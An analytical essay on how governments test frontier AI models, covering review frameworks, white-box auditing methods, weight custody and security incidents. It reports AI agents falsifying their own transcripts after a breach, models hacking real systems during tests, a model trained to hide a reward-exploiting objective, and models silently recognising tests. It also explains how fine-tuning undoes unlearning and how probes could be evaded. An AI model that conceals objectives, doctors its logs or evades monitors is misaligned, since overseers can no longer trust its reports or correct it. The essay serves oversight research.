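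President Trump added a second process on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That maximum is about 21 business days, roughly the minimum that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

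The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government soon put pressure on developers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received permission for a broad launch in July. The Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the administration, calls the system voluntary "in name only" but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Developers have good reason to volunteer their models after seeing a competitor's withdrawn.

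The White House went through the unpublished framework for these reviews with leading developers on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings, gives the main points:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- Officials from several parts of government carry out the review.
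- Models stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Employees have limited access to the models during the review.

Nolan interprets the last point as referring to the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which most other rules barely address.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but the developer has little time to fix any problems they find. Submitting an earlier version would leave more time for fixes, though someone would have to test the model again afterwards.

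The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in a voluntary review: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The choice of test is another limitation, because the order designates models based on hacking ability. A model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in biology might not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

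Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it doesn't justify secrecy about which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts or what happens when a model fails. Companies outside the August meeting can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, and nobody outside the process can judge what a clean result means. The administration agreed in September to give documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. It later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

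### The dispute over who tests first

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release, but only voluntarily. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 and had not explained why. The institute had found serious misbehaviour in Mythos 5 two months earlier, and without access it couldn't test whether the new version behaved better.

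Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable for a model that is good at hacking, but it explains delaying the institute's access better than excluding the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones.

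The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The reversal may not last, because no public rule protects it. Two days after the Telegraph's report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

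A regulator can have skilled testers and good relations with developers and still lose access at short notice, as happened in Britain. It also needs access to each new version, since finding no problems in one model is weak evidence that its successor has none. If both governments tested the model at the same time under the same restrictions, they could address the American concern about security without excluding the British.

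### Europe's dependence on offers

The European Commission was in a weaker position in the first half of 2026, when it depended on developers to offer access to their models. The Decoder reports that a Commission spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, which the company had limited to selected technology partners and security companies.

The Commission also seemed unprepared to use the access OpenAI had offered. It had not decided whether the model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, should go to the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department, and it gave no details of how it would keep the access secure. Since 2 August the Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, so it no longer has to wait for an offer. It still needs skilled testers and a secure place for them to work.

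## What access to a model's internals adds

Testers with white-box access can fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities, use its gradients and activations to search for failures, and try to interpret its internal representations. The evidence that these methods help is strongest for fine-tuning and most mixed for interpretation.

Casper and colleagues made the general case for access to a model's internals in a 2024 paper. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models consisted of questioning the models and reading limited documentation. One of the paper's arguments is that testers can try almost none of the possible inputs, so a clean result can't rule out a failure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different inputs of 20 tokens. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying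 flaw.

Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but their paper surveyed other researchers' methods and did not measure how much more an auditor would find with deeper access. They also acknowledged that attacks written by people were among the most effective against language models, and that nobody knew how to explain networks thoroughly beyond simple tasks. Later experiments show more clearly what each method adds.

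### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability

A model may fail a dangerous task because its developer trained it to refuse, because the developer tried to remove the relevant knowledge, or because the model is deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning can help in all these cases. For the imaginary hacking tests, the steps might be:

1. Divide the tasks into two groups and write good solutions to one group.
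2. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it on the solutions.
3. Test the copy on the other group of tasks.
4. Repeat the exercise with a weaker model that clearly lacks the ability.

The weaker model is a control, because fine-tuning can give a model new abilities as well as bring out abilities it already had. If the frontier model's success rate rises from 12% to 60% and the weaker model's from 3% to 6%, the solutions alone probably don't explain the frontier model's gain. The comparison is imperfect, since a stronger model may learn more from the same examples. Whether an ability is new or was already there matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it in the same way.

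In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge fine-tuning can recover after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved the model at eight points during each method's training and added one ready-made model, for a total of 65 to test.

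They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five of the attacks searched for inputs that would bring the knowledge back, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations. A multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores 25%, measured the result. The original model scored 70%. These are the scores for four of the unlearning methods:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
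|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested the first model only through its inputs would conclude that the knowledge was gone, but fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. The last method was the most resistant to fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

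On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Unlearning that left the model usable could be undone within 16 steps of training. That is very little training to teach a subject from scratch, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

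Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so the experiment doesn't compare black-box with white-box access. It suggests that fine-tuning was the most useful white-box technique for finding suppressed knowledge.

A regulator should interpret a fine-tuning test according to how people will get the model. For an open-weight model that had undergone representation rerouting, the relevant score would be 66%, because users can fine-tune the model as the testers did. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no tampering before the company released the weights. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, 28% is closer to what these attackers could achieve, though a better attack may be found later. For the closed model, the fine-tuning result is a cautious estimate, and a regulator that treated it as the actual risk would block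 some models that customers could not misuse.

Tampering results modestly improved predictions of how a model would fare against the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 using input attacks alone to 0.83 using both input and tampering attacks.

All the models came from one small Llama model, and a multiple-choice test is very different from a week of hacking. The method is becoming more standardised. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit so that researchers can compare models under the same conditions. It also notes that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones, so fine-tuning a closed model now may show what anyone will be able to do with an open one next year.

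### Searching for failures with gradients and activations

Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights. An examiner can instead keep the weights fixed and use gradients to calculate how changing the input would affect the chance of a particular bad output. With an image, software can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases that chance. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so the software uses the gradient to shortlist replacement words, tries them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, which human testers would be unlikely to try.

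Testers without access to gradients can estimate them from a large number of queries, which is slow, or develop an attack on an open-weight model and try it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. A regulator can therefore get part of the benefit of gradients without any special access, and the case for gradient access is weaker than the case for fine-tuning access, at least for language models.

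An examiner can also alter the activations directly, looking for a small change in one layer that makes the model misbehave. Activations are numbers, so the examiner can change them by small amounts, which isn't possible with words. This could help find a behaviour that only one particular input triggers, since the examiner doesn't have to guess the input. If no small change causes the behaviour, that is more reassuring than a failed search for a bad input. If one does, it may be a false alarm, because there may be no real input that produces those activations. In experiments by Che and colleagues, models that were more vulnerable to changed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks, so the method provides some information about real risks.

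### Reading what a model represents

The simplest way to read activations is with a probe trained to detect one thing. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Testing the model's answers can reveal cases of pandering. But if a probe can't tell from the activations whether a user said they were liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics than tests that find no pandering. A weak probe might miss the information, however, and even if a probe finds it, the model may not use it in its answers.

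Probes take little enough compute for routine use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The main limitation of probes is that somebody has to decide in advance what to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It breaks a model's activations into recurring patterns, called features, which researchers label by reading the texts where each one appears. It can miss concepts that were rare in the text used to train it.

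In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced a tool that produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The tool records an activation, h, from the model.
2. One copy of the model writes a description of h.
3. Another copy, which sees only the description, produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
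4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 means the estimates are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. The tools in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

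Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, even if some of its statements are false. The descriptions made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't reduce them. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

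A false detail does little harm if examiners treat the descriptions as leads to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers followed this lead to the training data and confirmed it by finding faulty examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

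The tool also helps detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which testing through an interface can't do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to describe Opus 4.6's activations at 50 points in each transcript, and recorded whether any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had such a description, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate was 4% in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, and both transcripts behind that figure were conversations about designing tests.

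Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the rate, which suggests that the tool detects something real, but the readings don't measure how often a model recognises a test. On one evaluation, the model wrote about being tested more often than the tool detected it, apparently because 50 points cover so little of a long answer. A regulator could use the readings to choose the more convincing of two versions of a test, but shouldn't treat a reading of 5% as proof that the model didn't recognise the test in the other 95% of runs.

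Compute limits how many activations an examiner can read. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. A regulator would most want to read activations from long transcripts of agents at work, and examiners would have to choose which parts to describe.

### A model with a hidden objective

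In the best-known test of white-box auditing, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents, some of which described an invented academic paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor, were not. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal what it was doing.

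Four teams tried to find the objective in the original auditing game. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only an interface failed. Because all three successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Later work with AI agents as auditors better separates the value of access to internals from the value of access to training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successes depended crucially on the training data. In one experiment, agents with a sparse autoencoder found the model's objective when researchers had trained the autoencoder on the same data as the model, but failed when its training data left out the documents about the invented paper. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

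Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent different combinations of tools. The agent could always talk to the model, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its own odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

| What else the agent had | Result |
|---|---|
| A sparse autoencoder trained on general text | No reliable improvement |
| Written descriptions of activations, without training data | The agent could find the objective |
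| A search tool for the pre-training data | The agent did well, and descriptions gave no further benefit |
| A search tool for all the training data | The agent did worse than with the pre-training data alone, but descriptions helped |

The last result is surprising because the agent had more information. It apparently assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and searched there, but the revealing documents were in the pre-training data.

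In this case, either the model's internals or its training data could reveal the objective on its own. Searching the data was much simpler, but it worked because the model had learned its objective from documents that described it. An agent that searched for "reward model" found them almost at once. If a real model picked up a bad objective by being rewarded for the wrong behaviour, there might be no such document to find.

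The written descriptions also succeeded partly because the researchers read a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant pattern. Descriptions from tools trained on a later layer covered some of the model's odd habits but not the reward models behind them. A regulator auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read and would have to pay for several attempts.

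Anthropic has since planted the same objective in a larger open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and released it for other researchers to study. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover the objective. A feature related to reinforcement learning was active in the model's internals, which might have given an auditor a clue. These tests all cover only one kind of planted secret. Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, which should give a better idea of how often each tool works.

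### Interpretability in December 2026

Researchers once hoped to do much more with access to a model's internals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards, and to describe what dangerous knowledge a model has. A regulator that could describe this knowledge could skip much of the testing, but nobody can do so reliably yet.

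On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful now or within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

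Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, a regulator would need to know how billions of these parts combine to produce a decision, which is much harder than labelling them one at a time.

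Regulators need these tools partly because a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which is easier to read than its activations, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a regulator that relies on chain of thought will learn less about each new model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so it would be risky to assume that reading activations will provide the missing information.

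Investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to work without the models' internals. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The evidence came mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found that they had made small changes to about 7% of those it evaluated.

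Investigators can reproduce a model's activations from the time of an incident almost exactly by running an accurate transcript through the same version of the model, so they don't need a recording. But that version has to be available, and OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model. Unless developers have a duty to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, a right to examine the internals may be worthless. Such a duty would cost a developer little more than storage.

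### Doing the work on the developer's machines

All of these methods need the weights, but the regulator doesn't need to hold a copy of them. When Casper and colleagues compared auditing techniques by the access each requires, the only thing that an auditor couldn't do with the weights still on the developer's servers was copy them. Examiners can work through a secure remote connection or at the developer's offices:

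| Method | What examiners bring | What they take away |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Example solutions and unseen tasks | Scores and transcripts |
| Searching for failures | A description of the bad behaviour and a search program | Inputs that cause it |
| Reading activations | Transcripts and a probe or other tool | Readings for each transcript |

Working at the developer's offices can be better than having a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning a large model well depends on code and settings that developers often spend weeks or months refining, according to Casper and colleagues. Examiners on site can use that code and ask the people who wrote it for help. A regulator with only the weights would have to recreate the code and have enough chips to run it.

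*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, and mentions a first pilot with OpenAI. These evaluators could ask for white-box work without anyone moving the weights, if their agreement with the developer gives them the right to.

Under this arrangement, examiners still have to trust that the model they are given is the one the company uses or plans to release, and that the activations and gradients they receive are genuine. Their fine-tuning examples and probes also pass through the developer's computers. A developer that knew what a probe was meant to detect could train the next model to avoid setting it off, and the probe would then detect nothing even if the problem remained.

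The developer also controls how much computing power the examiners get and how long they can stay. A legal right to access, with a guaranteed minimum of computing power and time, would reduce that problem without moving the weights. A separate copy of the weights would let the regulator keep its tests secret and work for as long as it liked. It would not prove that the regulator had the right model, because a developer willing to run the wrong version for an examiner could just as easily hand over the wrong weights.

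## Whether a government can use its own copy of the weights

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the U.S. federal government demand a copy of a model's weights. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate in September 2025. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and create a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

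Developers would have to give the department the materials the programme needs. These may include a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and architecture (the design of the network). A developer that refused could not sell or release the system, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Because the duty covers only what is "necessary", a developer could argue that the tests don't require the weights.

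The sponsors mainly argue that the government knows too little. Senator Hawley says in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that testing would leave Congress and the public better informed about the risks. Blumenthal says AI companies have rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) because officials would learn how a system was made before the public could use it. MIRI regrets that the bill doesn't require disclosure before training or internal use. These are good reasons for the government to examine a model, but they don't explain why it needs to hold the weights.

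The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside organisations, the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill at a hearing on 30 September.

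S. 2938 provides no money for the programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Trump America AI Act Is a Disaster* criticises another bill's similar demand for weights for also lacking funding, and adds that the programme would duplicate the work of CAISI, the government's existing testing body. S. 2938 also doesn't specify how the department must protect its copies, which outside assessors may use them or when it must delete them.

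Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the government access to frontier models, but not to get its approval before releasing them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident.

### The hardware

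Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of weights, so suppose a model has a trillion. If each weight takes 8 bits, or one byte, the whole set takes one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder, because the chips have to hold all the weights in fast memory. With 80 gigabytes on each chip:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips

The model would nearly fill these 13 chips, and it also needs memory for activations when it processes text, so a regulator would probably use two servers with eight chips each. Newer chips have more memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, could barely hold the model.

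Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory, because the training software stores several numbers for each weight. A common method uses 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages of past gradients, which help to set the size of the next adjustment

A trillion weights then need 16 terabytes, or 200 chips of 80 gigabytes. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. If the added weights equal 1% of the original number, they need 160 gigabytes, and 15 chips can hold everything except the activations. This method is often enough to remove refusals, but full fine-tuning may bring out more of a model's ability.

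Some models are larger. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. The table gives the minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips, before any allowance for activations:

| Task | One trillion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model at 8 bits a weight | 13 | 35 |
| Run it at 16 bits a weight | 25 | 70 |
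| Fine-tune a small set of added weights | 15 | 41 |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 200 | 560 |

A government can afford the chips. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour for each chip, 16 chips cost about $420,000 a year, and 200 chips cost another $430,000 for a month. The Department of Energy also runs large supercomputers at its national laboratories. However, a regulator that rents chips has to put the weights, a developer's most valuable secret, on a cloud provider's machines, and the largest cloud providers build AI models too. For a closed model, the regulator would probably need chips in its own secure building, which would cost more and take longer to set up.

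### The software and the staff

With the weights and enough chips, a regulator still doesn't have the product that customers use. It needs several other things from the developer:

| What else the regulator needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The software that runs the model, and its settings | The model runs slowly, or gives worse answers than it should |
| The system prompt and tools | The model behaves differently from the product |
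| The scaffold that manages long tasks | Tests underestimate what the model can do as an agent |
| The filters on requests and answers | Nobody can test whether the safeguards work |

CAISI met mild versions of these problems with an open-weight model whose developer had published instructions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that the developer recommended. CAISI also had to choose between an 8-bit and a 16-bit version, and used the 8-bit one because the company appeared to serve it to customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two of the company's published tests and compared the scores. The developer of a closed model would have to supply equivalent instructions and reference scores in confidence.

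Skilled people may be harder to find than chips. An illustrative team might have three engineers to run the model, three to fine-tune it, six testers, a head of security and someone watching for intruders at all times. Filling that last post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays, which brings the team to 18. At $300,000 each, they would cost $5.4 million a year, more than six times the rent for the chips. A team that tests through an interface also needs testers, but it can do without most of the engineers and some of the security staff.

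The regulator's engineers would have to start again for each developer and each major design change. Some of the software may not run on the regulator's machines. Google, for example, uses chips that it designed itself.

### What American testers did with open weights

A small government body can get a large model running quickly, at least when the developer has published instructions for running it. CAISI has done so with Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on cloud servers it controlled and dated its assessment 8 July, about three weeks after the release. It had done much the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

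Having the weights gave CAISI some advantages over testing through the developers' interfaces. Neither company could see the questions, change the model during a test or send the testers a special version. CAISI could also test the model separately from the service built around it. When it tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, it found that they censored politically sensitive answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the censorship appeared to be part of the model, because the testers were running the weights themselves, without DeepSeek's filters.

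The ability to keep questions secret was valuable. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are its scores for V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
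| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | Secret | 44% | 60% |

The gap in programming was three times as large on the secret test as on the public one. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But the two tests also involve different work, so the comparison doesn't prove that DeepSeek did this. V4 Pro also did poorly on the public hacking test, which DeepSeek had left out of its own report, so part of the difference came from the choice of tests.

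CAISI ran the secret test on the closed American models without their weights, though, by giving them PortBench through cloud interfaces. It only had to trust the companies not to keep the questions or tamper with the answers. An American agency has good reason not to trust a Chinese company in this way, but it can make a binding agreement with an American one.

CAISI also did not use the technique that benefits most from having the weights. It downloaded them but then used the model much as a customer would. It did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, and neither report describes fine-tuning a model or reading its activations.

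Refusals probably affect some test results more than others. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known weaknesses in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos scored 57%. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten of these tasks, so refusals probably didn't lower its score. But it refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests and some sensitive questions about biology. A criminal who downloads the model can remove those refusals, so CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound. CAISI could have measured a version without refusals. It doesn't explain why it didn't, and it may do such work without publishing it.

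Park reports that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They found that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive hacking. CAISI (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench, the highest score for an open-weight model at the time. Moonshot may have shared the weights early, but testers can get both results through an interface. The agencies had these results before the release, while Moonshot could still change its plans, whereas the assessment of GLM-5.2 came after anyone could download the model.

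### Another place to steal from

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the best-known study of weight theft for RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports that they found 38 distinct methods of attack. They estimated which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states, could carry out each one, and defined five levels of security.

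A second copy gives all these attackers another target. Suppose five developers have one frontier model each, and each has a 2% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. On average, thieves take 0.10 models a year. If a regulator holds copies of all five and has a 5% chance of a break-in that takes everything, the average rises to about 0.35. Even if the regulator is as secure as the developers, the average doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. These percentages are invented, but a regulator that collects every developer's weights in one place has to protect them better than the developers do.

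A regulator that holds a copy of the weights can limit how fast data leaves its network. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in about two and a quarter hours. If the regulator's machines could send out no more than one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 1,000 days. Testers could still work under that limit, because they mostly need to take out text, and ten million tokens of text take up only about 40 megabytes. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so the regulator would also have to vet its staff and control who can enter the room.

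METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how ordinary mistakes can defeat careful plans. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that an AI had helped to write (METR, 2026). A flaw in the software silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 of usage on public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use models so heavily that high usage and strange errors seemed normal.

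In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database wrongly contained some sensitive material from AI models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had also tested that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

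The keys and transcripts that METR holds can do much less damage than weights. A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but there is no way to disable a stolen copy of the weights. A government would have more money for security than a nonprofit, but it would also attract more capable attackers.

A regulator that runs a model also has to keep it from attacking other people. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests with their cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to an outside evaluator's test environment that was mistakenly set up to give the models internet access. MacCarthy's (2026) *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that a similar mistake by Irregular let a Meta model alter another company's systems.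 Such mistakes can also happen when testers use an interface, but a regulator running its own copy would have to detect and stop the attack without the developer's monitoring.

The other materials in S. 2938 may be even harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the theft of the methods that make models better. A regulator can isolate the weights on one machine because they are a single file, but the methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Having examiners work at the developer's offices therefore protects the weights well but protects the methods much less, because examiners remember what they have seen.

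### Tests the developer cannot watch

The best argument for a copy during a review is that the developer can't see what the examiners are doing, so it can't train its next model to pass their tests. This matters most for tests that are hard to replace, such as a set of hacking tasks that took experts months to write.

Examiners who work at the developer's offices can't hide their test questions from the company. The company can agree not to keep the questions, which is easy to arrange and may be enough when the regulator trusts the company. The regulator can check later whether a new model does suspiciously well on old questions.

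A regulator could also bring its own two servers to the developer's site and put them in a locked room without a network connection. The developer would load the weights, and the examiners would run their tests in private. The examiners would take the results with them after both sides had checked that they contained only text and scores. The developer would keep or destroy the drives. The regulator would get most of the privacy that having its own copy would provide, and the weights would never leave the site. The regulator would still need the developer's software and some help starting the model.

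A secure enclave aims to do the same thing with hardware. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test might go like this:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the regulator sends in the encrypted questions.
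4. The program runs the test, and only the agreed results come out.

An enclave hides the regulator's questions from the developer and the weights from the regulator. Both have to trust the company that made the chips, and a flaw in the hardware could expose either side's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and similar tools could allow deeper access. They also think these tools must become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them widely. Enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They also suit a fixed set of secret questions better than an open-ended investigation, which would be slow because the two sides have to agree on a new program whenever examiners want to try something unexpected.

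### Keeping the model after an incident

After a serious incident, investigators may want to run the same version of the model under the same conditions, to see how often it repeats the behaviour and what prevents it. They can't do this if the developer has deleted or changed the model. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved. A government copy would have let them do so, but only if the government had collected the right version before the incident.

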